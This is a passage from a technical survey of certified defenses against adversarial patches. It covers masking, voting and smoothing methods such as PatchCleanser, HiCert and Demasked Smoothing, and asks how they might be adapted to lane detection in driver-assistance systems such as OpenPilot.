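The certificate fails if any mask changes the label on the clean image, and the defense then also raises a false alarm. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the basic check on ImageNet with masks for patches covering 2% of the image. It gave false alarms on 16.0% of the images that the classifier labeled correctly. At 20 frames a second, this rate would mean about three false alarms a second, although ImageNet's photos of objects are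 a poor guide to roads. An attacker can also trigger the alert on purpose and leave the system without a label.

The same researchers developed HiCert to certify images whose label changes under some masks. The classifier gives each label a confidence between 0 and 1. HiCert certifies an image if this confidence is below a threshold τ for every masked version that gets a wrong label. In operation, it raises an alert if any masked version gets a different label from the unmasked image, or the same label with a confidence below τ.

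The argument again rests on the mask that hides the patch, since the attacker can't change the classifier's label or confidence under that mask. If that label is correct, it differs from the attacker's wrong label, which triggers an alert. If it is wrong, its confidence is below τ, which triggers an alert even if the two labels match.

With τ at 0.8 and 2% patches, certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 69.3% to 82.0%, just below the clean accuracy of 82.5%, but false alarms rose from 16.0% to 48.6% of correctly labeled images. With τ at 0.5, certified accuracy was 77.9% and the false alarm rate was 25.6%. Certified accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of a detector. With τ at 1, HiCert's output is useless because it raises an alert on every image, yet it also certifies every image, so its certified accuracy equals the clean accuracy.

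Images without a certificate were still a weakness. When the team attacked the basic check, a wrong label got through without an alert for more than a quarter of the ImageNet images.

### Two rounds of masks for certified recovery

To recover the label, a defense must also work out which of the conflicting labels is correct. PatchCleanser first applies each mask on its own, and if all the labels agree, it outputs that label. If they disagree, it runs a second round, combining each mask that gave a minority label with every other mask in turn. If a minority label stays the same across all these combinations, PatchCleanser outputs it. Otherwise, it outputs the majority label.

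In the six-pixel example, the possible combinations of one or two masks are A, B, C, AB, AC and BC. The certificate requires that the classifier output "stop" for all six on the clean image. When the attacker changes pixels 4 and 5, the inputs under B, AB and BC stay the same, so these still give "stop". The attacker can influence only A, C and AC, which leaves the following cases:

- A and C both give "stop". All three masks agree, and the output is "stop".
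- A and C both give "yield". B is now in the minority, but adding A or C to it still gives "stop", so the output is "stop".
- Only one of them, say A, gives "yield". Adding B to A gives "stop", so A's label does not survive and the output is the majority label, "stop".
- A and C give two different wrong labels. Whichever label PatchCleanser treats as the majority, only "stop" can survive the second round.

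The argument holds for any number of masks. A wrong label always fails the second round, because the prediction changes when a mask covers the patch. If the majority label is wrong, the mask that covers the patch produces the correct label as a minority prediction, and that label passes the second round.

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran PatchCleanser with a vision transformer on ImageNet. PatchCleanser certified 66.4% of images against patches covering 1% of the image and 59.0% against patches covering 3%, while clean accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. Its main drawback is that the classifier has to process many masked images.

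CertMask is meant to avoid the second round of masking. Its masks overlap so that exactly k of them cover each possible patch position (k = 6 in the main tests). If the labels disagree, CertMask outputs the label that appears exactly k times, or the majority label if no label does. The number of classifier runs grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square. Lyu and colleagues report certified accuracies of 77.6% against 1% patches and 74.0% against 3% patches, 11 and 15 points higher than PatchCleanser's.

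CertMask's figures should not count as certified recovery without a proof that the vote finds the correct label. All four theorems in the paper concern only how the masks cover the image. In the six-pixel example, where k is 1, an attacker who produces "yield" under A and "no entry" under C makes all three labels appear exactly once, so the rule cannot single out "stop". With a larger k, an attacker could change the correct label's count by letting a few masks that miss the patch give that label too. One round of agreement is enough for certified detection, and CertMask's figures are close to those of good certified detectors.

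### Certificates for images that already contain a patch

The certificates described so far apply to clean test images, but an image captured while driving may contain a patch. The vehicle could still run PatchCleanser's certification check on that image. In the MRCert paper, Zhou and colleagues prove that the check always fails when a patch has changed the label of an image that would have passed without the patch. Masking the patch restores the original label, which breaks the agreement the check requires. A system that accepted only certified labels would therefore reject its camera image in every such attack, even when PatchCleanser had recovered the correct label.

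MRCert combines up to four masks. It certifies a patched image if the label predicted under one mask stays the same when any three more masks are added. Changing any single patch-sized region of the patched image then cannot alter the recovered label. The clean image differs from the patched one in only one such region, so it must have the same label.

The researchers tested this on 500 attacked ImageNet images. Among the images whose label the patch had changed, MRCert recovered and certified the correct label for 35.1% with 16 × 16 patches (0.5% of the image) and 24.8% with 32 × 32 patches (2%). PatchCURE, a faster relative of PatchCleanser, certified none. The extra masks make clean images harder to certify. Against 2% patches, MRCert certified 39.5% of clean images and PatchCURE certified 53.4%.

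The table compares the defenses on clean ImageNet images with 2% patches. Its figures come from the PatchGuard paper by Xiang and colleagues, a paper by Lyu and colleagues, and the HiCert and MRCert papers by Zhou and colleagues. Differences in the underlying networks explain part of the gaps. The detectors' clean accuracy does not count false alarms as errors.

| Defense | Guarantee | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
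|---|---|---|---|
| Derandomized smoothing | Recovery | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| PatchGuard | Recovery | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| ViP (voting with a vision transformer) | Recovery | 70.8% | 41.4% |
| PatchCleanser | Recovery | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| MRCert | Recovery, including patched inputs | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| CertMask | Recovery claimed, vote unproven | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| Minority Reports, adapted to a newer network | Detection | 75.5% | 56.3% |
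| ViP (masking with a vision transformer) | Detection | 83.7% | 74.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | Detection | 82.5% | 82.0% |

### When a mask hides the decisive part

How well masking works depends heavily on the task. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. They used a 6 × 6 grid of masks, which gives 666 combinations of one or two masks. An image is certified only if the network labels it correctly under every combination. With normal training, a small network certified only 1.7% of images and a ResNet-50 4.8%.

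A traffic sign's meaning usually depends on a small symbol in the middle, so masking the center causes more errors than masking the edge. In the small network, a single mask at the edge of the image caused an error rate of about 3%, while each of the four masks over the center caused 50 to 59%. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test received a certificate, because 30, 50 and 80 look alike once a mask hides the digits.

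Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on images with two of the defense's masks applied, choosing central masks more often. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% for the small network and 60.0% for the ResNet-50, while clean accuracy with the defense fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points, respectively. The proof is unchanged because only the classifier is different.

The researchers also tested the defense against actual patch attacks. The defended ResNet-50 classified 85.7% of the attacked images correctly after the new training and 74.6% after normal training. The attack targeted the undefended network, so an adaptive attack could lower accuracy further, and the certified 60.0% is the safer figure. The experiment used 2,000 test images, digital patches and one training run per setting. The gain is large enough that these limits probably don't change the main finding, but the exact percentages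 could shift.

### From a label to a lane position

Masks can be applied to a lane detector's input as easily as to a classifier's, but the lane detector's output is harder to protect. A classifier can still recognize a stop sign when a mask hides one corner, because the rest of the image supports the same label. A lane detector must give a position in every image row, and most of the evidence for each position lies in that row. If a mask hides the lane line between 10 and 20 m ahead, the network has to infer its position there from the visible stretches, the other line or earlier frames. This may work well on a straight road and less well where a curve begins. Training the network on masked images could improve its estimate, but cannot supply information that the rest of the image lacks.

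The masks also have to be larger than the patch. A 1 m square patch on the road can take up about 171 × 33 pixels of OpenPilot's 512 × 256 input. With the 6 × 6 layout of the traffic-sign study, each mask would measure 227 × 70 pixels, or 12% of the input. Some pairs of these masks would hide both lines of a 3.6 m lane from about 11 to 40 m ahead, and certified recovery would require the model to output correct lane positions even then. Setting the patch size limit in meters instead of pixels would avoid this extreme. However, any mask that hides the 36 m patch in the Dirty Road Patch study also hides the lane lines along the patch's whole length.

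The voting defenses have a similar problem, because when that patch is 7 m ahead, it overlaps every vertical strip of the network's input and can corrupt every vote. Even with a small patch, the strips would be voting on different things, since one might contain the left line at 15 m and another the right line at 30 m. PatchGuard deletes the strongest evidence, which would probably often be the lane marking itself.

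Agreement also needs a new definition, because class labels can match exactly but the lane positions from two masked images will nearly always differ slightly. A lane defense therefore has to treat positions within some tolerance as agreeing, and that tolerance becomes part of the error that the proof allows. Interval bounds don't need a definition of agreement because they give a range for any number a network outputs, including a lane position. But these bounds were already loose for small networks on 32 × 32 photos, and a useful range for steering may be only a few tens of centimeters wide.

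A patch split into several pieces makes certification even harder. Against two separate patches, a defense like PatchCleanser must combine four masks to recover the label. In the MRCert study, neither PatchCURE nor a voting defense could certify any image against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels, each covering 4.6% of the image. The Dirty Road Patch attack still worked when its patch was split into eight pieces.

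If a network carries memory from frame to frame, as the one in OpenPilot 0.7.0 does, masking the current frame does not undo the effect that the patch in earlier frames has already had on that memory. A classifier of single photos does not have this problem. A proof would have to cover the whole sequence of frames, or the defended network would have to work without the memory.

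## Certified patch defenses for semantic segmentation, applied to lanes

A semantic segmentation network labels every pixel of an image with a class such as road, car or sky. Lane segmentation is the same task with lane markings among the classes, so certified defenses for segmentation suit lane perception better than those for classifiers. These defenses must protect the label at every pixel, including pixels that a patch or a mask covers.

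### How far a patch's effect spreads

*Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on seven networks trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes filmed from a car. Six were convolutional networks fast enough for real-time use, and the seventh, SegFormer, was a transformer. The patches measured 200 × 200 pixels, or 1.9% of the image, and were placed at its center.

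The researchers measured the damage by mean intersection over union (mean IoU). The IoU for a class is the number of pixels given that class in both the network's output and the correct labels, divided by the number given that class in either. Mean IoU is the average over all classes. Compared with a patch of random noise, the attack lowered mean IoU by 4 to 13 percentage points in five of the six convolutional networks, by 39 points in the sixth (BiSeNetV2), and by 36 points in SegFormer.

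In the example images, the convolutional networks' errors stayed mostly near the patch, while SegFormer's reached distant regions, where it labeled sky and vegetation as "building". A convolution combines neighboring pixels, whereas a transformer's attention layers let any part of the image influence any other. The examples did not include BiSeNetV2, whose large loss is hard to explain by a purely local effect.

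Even local errors are a problem for lane centering, because a road-surface patch lies on or between the lane lines. In one example, the PIDNet-L network labeled a stretch of road around the patch as sidewalk. Cityscapes labels lane markings as road, so the experiment could not measure the patch's effect on the markings.

Patches built for one network hardly affected the others, changing their mean IoU by less than 0.3 points. Even so, a second network might not be a reliable cross-check, because dirty road patches made for one OpenPilot version often worked on others, and Shekhar and colleagues plan to develop patches that work on several networks at once.

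### Demasked Smoothing

Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, presented what they believed to be the first certified patch defense for segmentation. Their method, Demasked Smoothing, works with any segmentation network and doesn't require retraining. It has four steps:

1. Apply each mask in a fixed mask set to the image, which gives K masked images.
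2. Fill in the hidden parts of each masked image with an inpainting model, a network that reconstructs missing regions from what is visible.
3. Run the segmentation network on each of the K reconstructed images.
4. For certified recovery, give each pixel the label with the most votes. For certified detection, keep the label from the original image and raise an alert at every pixel where the K labels do not all match it.

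Inpainting is necessary because a segmentation network has to label the masked pixels too. If the masks are left black, the network treats them as objects. In a test on 200 images with the Swin transformer, removing inpainting cut the share of pixels that were both certified and correct from 62.9% to 21.2% for detection and from 47.1% to 18.6% for recovery.

For recovery, the most successful masks divide the image into columns as wide as the widest allowed patch. With five masks, the first shows columns 1, 6, 11 and so on, the second shows columns 2, 7, 12 and so on, and each mask hides everything else. Each column is visible in exactly one mask, and a patch can touch at most two neighboring columns, so it can affect at most two of the five segmentations.

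The first theorem covers recovery. Let T be the largest number of masks in which any single allowed patch is at least partly visible, and let K ≥ 2T + 1. If all K segmentations of the clean image give a pixel the same label c, the vote gives that pixel c in every patched version of the image.

To prove this, suppose an attacker adds a patch. At least K − T masks hide it completely. Under those masks, the inpainting model and the segmentation network receive the same input as before, so the votes are again for c. Since K ≥ 2T + 1, there are at least T + 1 such votes. The patch can change at most T votes, too few to outvote them.

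For column masks, T is 2, so five masks are needed. With exactly 2T + 1 masks, the vote must also be unanimous, because a patch that switched two votes could turn a four-to-one majority for "marking" into a three-to-two majority for "road".

Detection needs only one mask that hides the whole patch. If the patch is p pixels wide and each mask hides a column m pixels wide, the masks can start up to m − p + 1 pixels apart. For a 100-pixel patch and 150-pixel masks, a new mask starts every 51 pixels. Any patch that extends past the right edge of one mask then starts far enough right for a later mask to hide all of it.

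Under the second theorem, a pixel that raises no alert on either the clean image x or the patched image x′ has the same label in both. The proof applies the classifier argument to a single pixel. The mask that hides the patch gives the pixel the same label for x and x′, and without an alert, the pixel's label in each unmasked image must match that label.

Column masks can protect against patches larger than the stated patch area. A sufficiently narrow patch touches at most two columns even if it runs the full height of the image, so the certificate covers it regardless of its height. Similarly, row masks cover patches of any width up to a certain height.

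### Results on everyday scenes

Yatsura and colleagues tested the method mainly on ADE20K, a collection of indoor and outdoor photos with 150 classes, none of which is lane markings. The table shows their results with the transformer BEiT-B as the segmentation network. Certified recall is the share of a class's pixels that are correct and certified, averaged over classes. Large classes fill more than 20% of the images they appear in.

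| Guarantee and patch size | Masks | Certified and correct pixels | Certified recall, large classes | Certified recall, all classes | Mean IoU without a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, 1% | Columns | 63.6% | 57.3% | 32.6% | 53.1% |
| Detection, 1% | Rows | 58.3% | 50.1% | 26.7% | 53.1% |
| Recovery, 0.5% | Columns (K = 5) | 46.2% | 41.3% | 13.0% | 24.9% |
| Recovery, 0.5% | Rows (K = 5) | 31.7% | 16.7% | 4.8% | 16.3% |
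| Recovery, 0.5% | Blocks (K = 7) | 38.6% | 26.5% | 7.5% | 19.9% |
| Recovery, 0.5% | Blocks (K = 9) | 34.4% | 23.8% | 5.9% | 18.8% |

The block masks divide the image into rectangles the size of the patch. A patch can touch four blocks, so nine masks are required. Seven are enough if the blocks are arranged so that two of the four always belong to the same mask.

Detection leaves the network's output unchanged, so mean IoU stays at the undefended 53.1%. Recovery replaces that output with the vote, which cuts mean IoU by more than half even when no patch is present. Yatsura and colleagues acknowledge that recovery against large patches may not be accurate enough for practical use.

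The drawback of detection is false alerts. The researchers report a false alert ratio of 20.0% for column masks and define it as a share of the correctly labeled pixels. However, this ratio and the certified share add up to 83.6%, and the row-mask figures (25.2% and 58.3%) add up to nearly the same total. These totals would be expected if both figures are shares of all pixels and the network labels 83.6% of pixels correctly. In that case, about 24% of the correctly labeled pixels raise a false alert with column masks.

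Small classes do much worse than large ones. Under detection, large classes keep about four-fifths of their ordinary recall, but the average over all classes is half. The researchers give road as an example of a large class but leave it out of their list of large ADE20K classes, so the figures for large classes do not measure performance on roads. Lane markings are thin and fill little of the image, so they probably behave more like the small classes.

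The overall share of certified pixels can also hide complete failure. For comparison, Yatsura and colleagues applied derandomized smoothing directly to segmentation, blacking out everything outside one narrow strip. This certified 28.0% of pixels correctly but had a mean IoU of 0.4%, because the network usually labeled the black area as wall, and many of the photos contain walls. The same problem could arise with lanes. Two painted lines 10 cm wide cover less than 2% of OpenPilot's input, so a network that never reported a marking would be certified and correct on about 98% of the pixels. A test on lanes should therefore report certified recall for the markings alone.

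### Fitting the masks to a road patch

Column masks for recovery need at least five columns, so the patch must be narrower than a quarter of the image's width. With four columns, the fifth mask would hide the entire image and its vote would contain no information. Row masks similarly require the patch to be shorter than a quarter of the image's height.

The next table applies these limits to the footprints calculated earlier for the Dirty Road Patch study's patches and a 1 m square.

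| Patch and view | Share of width | Share of height | Column masks | Row masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 × 36 m at 7 m, full frame | 60% | 15% | Too wide | Fits |
| 5.4 × 36 m at 7 m, network input | 100% | 52% | Too wide | Too tall |
| 5.4 × 12 m at 7 m, network input | 100% | 39% | Too wide | Too tall |
| 1 m square at bottom of network input | 33% | 13% | Too wide | Fits |

Column masks fail for all four. On the network's input, they can protect only against patches up to about 0.75 m wide, because a wider patch would fill more than a quarter of the bottom row. Dividing the Dirty Road Patch into pieces does not help, because there were several pieces, each 1.8 m wide. For N separate patches, the theorem requires K ≥ 2NT + 1 column masks, so eight pieces would need 33.

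Row masks fit the 36 m patch in the full frame mostly because half of that frame shows no road. The patch is 133 pixels high, which divides the 874-pixel frame into seven rows. If the camera is level, the third mask shows only a strip above the horizon, so its vote on the lane lines depends on what the inpainting model generates from sky, trees and distant buildings. A marking pixel is certified only if this vote is also correct. At 65 mph, the row masks no longer fit by the third frame, because the patch is then closer than about 4.5 m and its visible part is too tall for five masks.

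The 1 m square is a more realistic case for row masks. The network's input then has eight rows, and two of the five masks leave only one row visible, which covers the road from 9.5 to 13 m ahead in one mask and from 13 to 22 m in the other. A good inpainting model could extend solid lines from such a strip along a straight road, but not into a curve that begins beyond it.

### Redrawing a hidden lane line

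Because each column or row is visible in only one recovery mask, a marking pixel can be certified only if the inpainting model reconstructs the marking in all the other masks. With five masks, one vote comes from the real marking and four from reconstructions.

Dividing the network's input into five columns would protect against patches about 0.6 m wide at the bottom of the image. For a car in the middle of a 3.6 m lane on a straight road, the leftmost column shows the left line from 6.4 to 10.7 m ahead and no part of the right line. The second column shows the left line from 10.7 to 32 m, the middle column shows both lines beyond 32 m, and the other two mirror the first two. To certify the right line at 20 m, the method has to reconstruct it from each column that doesn't show it, including the leftmost, which contains no information about whether the lane is 3.6 m or 2.7 m wide.

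The defended network would probably lose lane lines in ordinary driving, with no attacker involved, which is worse than failing to certify them. If the inpainting model fills the right line's position with plain asphalt in three of the five images, the vote labels the pixel as road. Fake markings are easier to rule out, since plain asphalt is easy to inpaint. Where all five votes are for road, no patch within the size limit can make a marking appear. For narrow patches, the method may therefore guarantee that no false lines appear on parts of the road, but not that real ones remain.

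Narrower columns make the task easier. With 20-pixel columns, the hidden gaps are 80 pixels wide, and a model could plausibly join a solid line across them. But 20 pixels at the bottom of the input correspond to a patch only 12 cm wide.

Dashed lines are harder to reconstruct than solid ones. On US highways, a dash is typically about 3 m long, followed by a 9 m gap. If the visible road shows only a gap, an inpainting model can't determine where the next dash begins. If it shows a single dash, the model may continue it as a solid line. Small shifts also affect segmentation accuracy, because a 10 cm wide marking is only about 3 pixels wide at 30 m. A line redrawn 10 cm to the side no longer overlaps the original, although an error of that size would hardly affect steering.

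ZITS, the inpainting model that Yatsura and colleagues used, was trained on general photos of places. Both theorems hold for any inpainting model that takes only the masked image as input, so a developer could train one on roads without weakening the proof. The choice of model strongly affects the results. In the recovery test, 47.1% of pixels were certified and correct with ZITS, compared with 32.1% with a weaker model.

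### When the patch covers the marking

Certified recovery requires the output to still show any part of a lane marking that a patch hides from the camera.

A certified recovery method, whether or not it uses masks, can certify the correct label for a lane dash that fits within the allowed patch size only if it would give the same label to plain asphalt in the dash's place. Take two images of the same road that are identical except that one has the dash and the other has plain asphalt there. Each image is a patched version of the other, so a certificate for either one requires the same label in both, and that label must be wrong in one of them.

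The conflict disappears if the label marks where the lane boundary runs instead of where there is paint. Many lane datasets already label dashed lines as continuous, and the surroundings of a gap or a patch usually show where the boundary continues. A certificate for a covered marking then means that the estimated boundary stays in place when someone hides a short piece of it. The network would also miss a real change to the boundary small enough to fit within the patch, which seems acceptable for a patch 1 m long but not for one 36 m long.

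### Detection with strips of road

Detection suits lanes better than recovery does because each mask can leave most of the road visible. The masks also only need to cover places where a patch could lie. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), a defense for classifiers that assign several labels to an image, likewise defines coverage relative to a stated set of patch locations.

For road-surface patches, the masks can be strips that span the road, with their lengths set in meters. To protect against any patch up to 1 m long, each strip could hide 6 m of road, with a new strip starting every 5 m. Ten strips would cover the road from 5 to 56 m ahead, whatever the patch's width. Except at the two ends of this range, each mask leaves the lane lines visible on both sides of a short gap, so the inpainting model only has to connect them.

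Masking the 36 m patch leaves much less of the road visible. When the patch's near edge reaches the bottom of the network's input, the mask has to hide 181 of the 208 pixel rows below the horizon. The visible road then starts 41 m ahead, where a 10 cm marking is about 2 pixels wide. The inpainting model would have to predict nearly the whole course of both lines, and false alerts would probably be common on any curved road.

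These false alerts also weaken the protection. Suppose a real marking disappears when the inpainting model fills in one of the strips. On a clean road, a pixel on that marking raises a false alert, so the second theorem does not apply to it. An attacker who places a patch in that strip may be able to make the network label the pixel as road in the original image and under every other mask. All the labels then agree, so the network misses the marking there without raising an alert.

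Even there, the defense still limits the attacker. If a pixel in a patched image raises no alert, its label must match the one the network predicts when the patch is masked and inpainted, which the patch cannot influence. The attacker can therefore only choose among labels that the network would give the clean road with one strip inpainted. For lanes, the quality of the inpainting determines both how often the system raises false alerts and what an attacker can do without raising an alert.

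Recovery offers a stronger certificate for driving images, of the same kind that MRCert provides for classifiers. It holds at every pixel where all K votes agree. Zhou and colleagues credit the idea to Yatsura and colleagues.

The patch can still prevent a pixel from being certified by changing a single vote. To guarantee in advance that a pixel will stay certified under attack, the masks must withstand two patches, which takes nine column masks. On the network's input, this halves the maximum patch width to about 0.38 m. Yatsura and colleagues tested this guarantee only for patches covering 0.1% of the image, where 42.0% of ADE20K pixels were certified and correct.

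### Why randomized smoothing does not cover patches

Randomized smoothing is the other main way to certify segmentation. In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) add random noise to many copies of an image, segment each copy and give every pixel its most common label. The method abstains at any pixel where a statistical test cannot show that this label's probability exceeds a threshold τ. The tests also have to account for the number of pixels, because each pixel adds a chance of a wrong certificate and an image can have two million of them.

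If the noise has standard deviation σ, the certified labels cannot change as long as the attacker's change to the image has a size of at most

R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The size of a change is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes over all pixels and color channels, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5 and τ = 0.95, R is 0.82, the largest radius that Fischer and colleagues tested on Cityscapes. At this radius, the method certified the correct class for 77% of pixels and abstained on 20%.

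This bound suits faint changes spread over the whole image, but a patch concentrates large changes in one place. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three color channels by 1 each, which has a size of √3, or about 1.7, twice the largest tested radius. The 36 m patch covers about 54,000 pixels of the full frame, and R = 0.82 would allow an average change of half a gray level out of 255 across those pixels. Covering every possible patch content at the same τ would require noise with a standard deviation about 245 times the range from black to white.

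The method also abstains mostly at class boundaries. A lane marking a few pixels wide is nearly all boundary, so the method would probably abstain there first.

Later work keeps the same kind of bound. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) removes the added noise with a diffusion model before segmentation. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) assigns an uncertain pixel to a broader class instead of abstaining. For lanes, replacing "marking" with "road surface" would discard the distinction the car needs.

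*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) avoids the noisy copies by building a network whose output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change to its input. This makes certification fast enough for real-time use, but the Cityscapes results cover only ℓ2 radii of 0.1 and 0.17, which are again far too small for a patch.

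Their choice of measures is more useful for lanes. Besides overall pixel accuracy, they bound the share of an object's pixels that the network could miss under attack. On medical images of polyps, this bound was 61% at a radius of 0.1, which shows how weak a guarantee can be for a small object. The same measure for lane markings would reveal a network whose certified pixels are mostly asphalt and sky.

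### Certified results on driving and lane data

Recent certified patch defenses, such as HiCert (Zhou et al.) and CertMask (Lyu et al.), have focused on classifiers. *SegGuard* (Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, 2024) defends scene segmentation against patches, but its defense is empirical because it trains the network against a patch generator.

No published work appears to certify lane segmentation against patches, but formal verification of driving networks may offer related results. In *Benchmarking Formal Verification for Autonomous Driving in the Wild*, Luo, Ma and Han (2023) tried to fill a gap in verification benchmarks for segmentation and object detection on the road. Massena and colleagues cite a related benchmark by the same group as a formal approach to patch attacks, so a certified patch result may exist for some driving images. Massena and colleagues also note that even leading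 verification competitions include only simple segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters, so such a result would probably not extend to a network used in a car.

*Certified Control* (2021) uses "certificate" in a different sense for lane lines. The perception system submits its proposed lines with the camera image, a bird's-eye transformation and color thresholds. A separate monitor then checks that the lines are geometrically plausible, for example parallel, and that they match markings in the image. This gives no guarantee against patches, because an attacker could paint bright parallel lines. The monitor might still catch the Dirty Road Patch, though. That patch contained only grays darker than lane paint and left the real markings unchanged, so the bent lines it made the system propose would have no paint beneath them.

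## Certifying lane detectors that output curves or row positions

Many lane detectors go beyond labeling pixels and output each lane line as either a position in each image row or a whole curve. A defense for such a detector has to limit how far a patch can shift these positions or curves.

### Output formats

Sato and Chen sort lane detectors into four families, namely segmentation, row-wise classification, whole-line anchors and curve fitting. Keypoint detectors, which mark single points on a line and then join them, are a fifth family. The table lists what each family outputs and what a certificate would have to guarantee.

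| Family | Example | Output | What a certificate must state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel masks | SCNN | A label for every pixel, to which software fits a curve | Which pixels keep their label, and how far the others can move the curve |
| Row anchors | UltraFast | For each line and each fixed row, one of many cells across the image, or "no line" | The chosen cell moves by at most a stated number of cells |
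| Keypoints | Heatmap networks | Points on the lines, which software groups into lines | Each point stays within a stated distance and in the same group |
| Whole-line anchors | LaneATT | A score and sideways offsets for each of many straight candidate lines | The winning candidate stays the same, and its offsets stay within limits |
| Direct regression | PolyLaneNet, OpenPilot 0.7.0 | Curve coefficients, or points along a path | The line's position at stated distances stays within an interval |

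### Which format held up best in 2021

Sato and Chen attacked one network from each of their four families, with the networks connected to OpenPilot's steering. They used 20 recorded highway drives and attacked each one once to the left and once to the right. They took the patch size (5.4 by 36 m) and the highway criterion for success from the Dirty Road Patch study. The attacker knew the network's internals. In a second attack, they searched for the best place for a painted line without access to those internals. The success rates below count a deviation to either side.

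| Network | Accuracy on clean benchmark images | Strayed without an attack | Patch success | Painted-line success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT (whole-line anchors) | 94% | 20% | 98% | 95% |
| SCNN (segmentation) | 89% | 30% | 98% | 70% |
| UltraFast (row anchors) | 87% | 25% | 90% | 93% |
| PolyLaneNet (curve fitting) | 72% | 5% | 78% | 48% |

PolyLaneNet was the least accurate network on the benchmark but the hardest to mislead on the road. Sato and Chen attribute part of this result to its bias toward straight lines, which helps on highways that are mostly straight. LaneATT was the most accurate network and the easiest to mislead. Sato and Chen suspect that its straight candidate lines make it sensitive to a painted line, but they could test only one network of that type.

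The comparison is weak evidence about the families themselves. OpenPilot's own network also belongs to the curve-fitting group, and patch attacks succeeded against it in 97.5% of scenarios in the Dirty Road Patch study. Even without an attack, three of the four networks strayed in at least a fifth of the drives, perhaps because their training images looked different from these recordings. The paper also tested patches made without knowledge of the network, but it reports the success rate for UltraFast as 48% in one place and 93% in another. Two later studies, the one from Graz and *Securing the Lane*, used only segmentation networks, so they do not update the ranking.

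### Row anchors and agreement within a tolerance

A row-anchor detector solves a small classification problem in each row, so the masking and voting proofs for classifiers apply to each row separately. Each run of the network on a masked image gives an answer for every row, so certifying all rows takes no more runs than certifying one.

The positions still only need to agree within a tolerance, which can be counted in cells. If a detector divides OpenPilot's 512-pixel-wide input into 100 cells, each cell is about 5 pixels wide, or 4 cm at a distance of 7 m and 17 cm at 30 m.

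For certified detection, the defense can compare the line's position in the unmasked image with its position under each mask, and raise an alert for the row if any two positions differ by more than τ cells. Suppose neither the clean nor the patched image raises an alert. One mask hides the whole patch, so the detector gives the same position for both images under that mask. Each unmasked position is within τ cells of that position, so the patch moves the line by at most 2τ cells. With τ = 1 and the cell widths above, this bound is 8 cm at 7 m and 34 cm at 30 m.

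Certified recovery can work with a similar tolerance. The defense applies every mask alone and paired with every other mask. For each mask, it computes the spread between the largest and smallest positions these runs give. It outputs the position that the mask with the smallest spread gives alone.

If all these positions lie within a range w on the clean image, a patch can move the output by at most 2w. The mask that hides the patch still has a spread of at most w on the patched image, because its masked images are the same with or without the patch. The chosen mask's spread is no larger. One of its combinations includes the mask that hides the patch, so that combination gives the same position as on the clean image. The output is within w of that position, which is within w of the clean output.

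Neither argument depends on cells, so both also work for a line's position in meters. As with the classifier defenses, the bound is tight only if the detector works well on masked images.

### Bounds from the median

The voting defenses can also be adapted to numeric outputs by replacing the majority vote with a median. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method, called median smoothing, for object detectors, which output the corner coordinates of a box around each object. It works like randomized smoothing for segmentation, but takes the median of each coordinate over the noisy copies instead of the most common label. An average would work poorly because a few extreme values can move it a long way. It would also put a box in the empty space between two positions if half of the copies placed the box on the left and half on the right.

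Let h_p(x) be the value below which a share p of the noisy outputs for image x falls, so that the median is h_0.5(x). If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker's change δ has an ℓ2 norm below ε, then

h_a(x) ≤ h_0.5(x + δ) ≤ h_b(x), with a = Φ(−ε/σ) and b = Φ(ε/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The proof treats whether the output is below a given value as a binary classification and applies the known bound for smoothed classifiers. With the experiments' values of σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, the median output under attack stays between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the clean outputs.

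The results were weak. The defense lowered average precision, a standard score for object detectors, from 48.7% to 32.0% without an attack, and the guaranteed score under attack was 4.2%. Each image took 2,000 runs. An actual attack lowered the share of objects found by only 1.1%, which suggests the bound is loose. The guarantee covers only changes that are small in the ℓ2 norm, so it has the same problem with patches as randomized smoothing for segmentation. Chiang and colleagues named patches as future work.

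For patches, masked views can replace the noisy copies. Suppose a defense produces K views of an image, with K odd, and a patch can affect at most T of them. The K clean positions of a lane line, sorted from smallest to largest, are v₁ to v_K, and their median is v_m, with m = (K + 1)/2. If K ≥ 2T + 1, the median after an attack lies between v_(m−T) and v_(m+T).

The upper limit follows from counting. On the clean image, at least m + T positions are no larger than v_(m+T). The patch changes at most T of them, so at least m are still no larger than v_(m+T), and the median cannot exceed that value. The same argument gives the lower limit.

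Take nine views that place the left lane line at these distances from the camera's center line, with T = 2:

1.62, 1.74, 1.78, 1.79, **1.80**, 1.82, 1.85, 1.90, 2.30 m

The median is 1.80 m, and a patch can move it only between the third and seventh values, 1.78 and 1.85 m. The poor estimate of 2.30 m does not affect this interval. With only five views, the interval would run from the smallest value to the largest, and one poor estimate would make it too wide to be useful.

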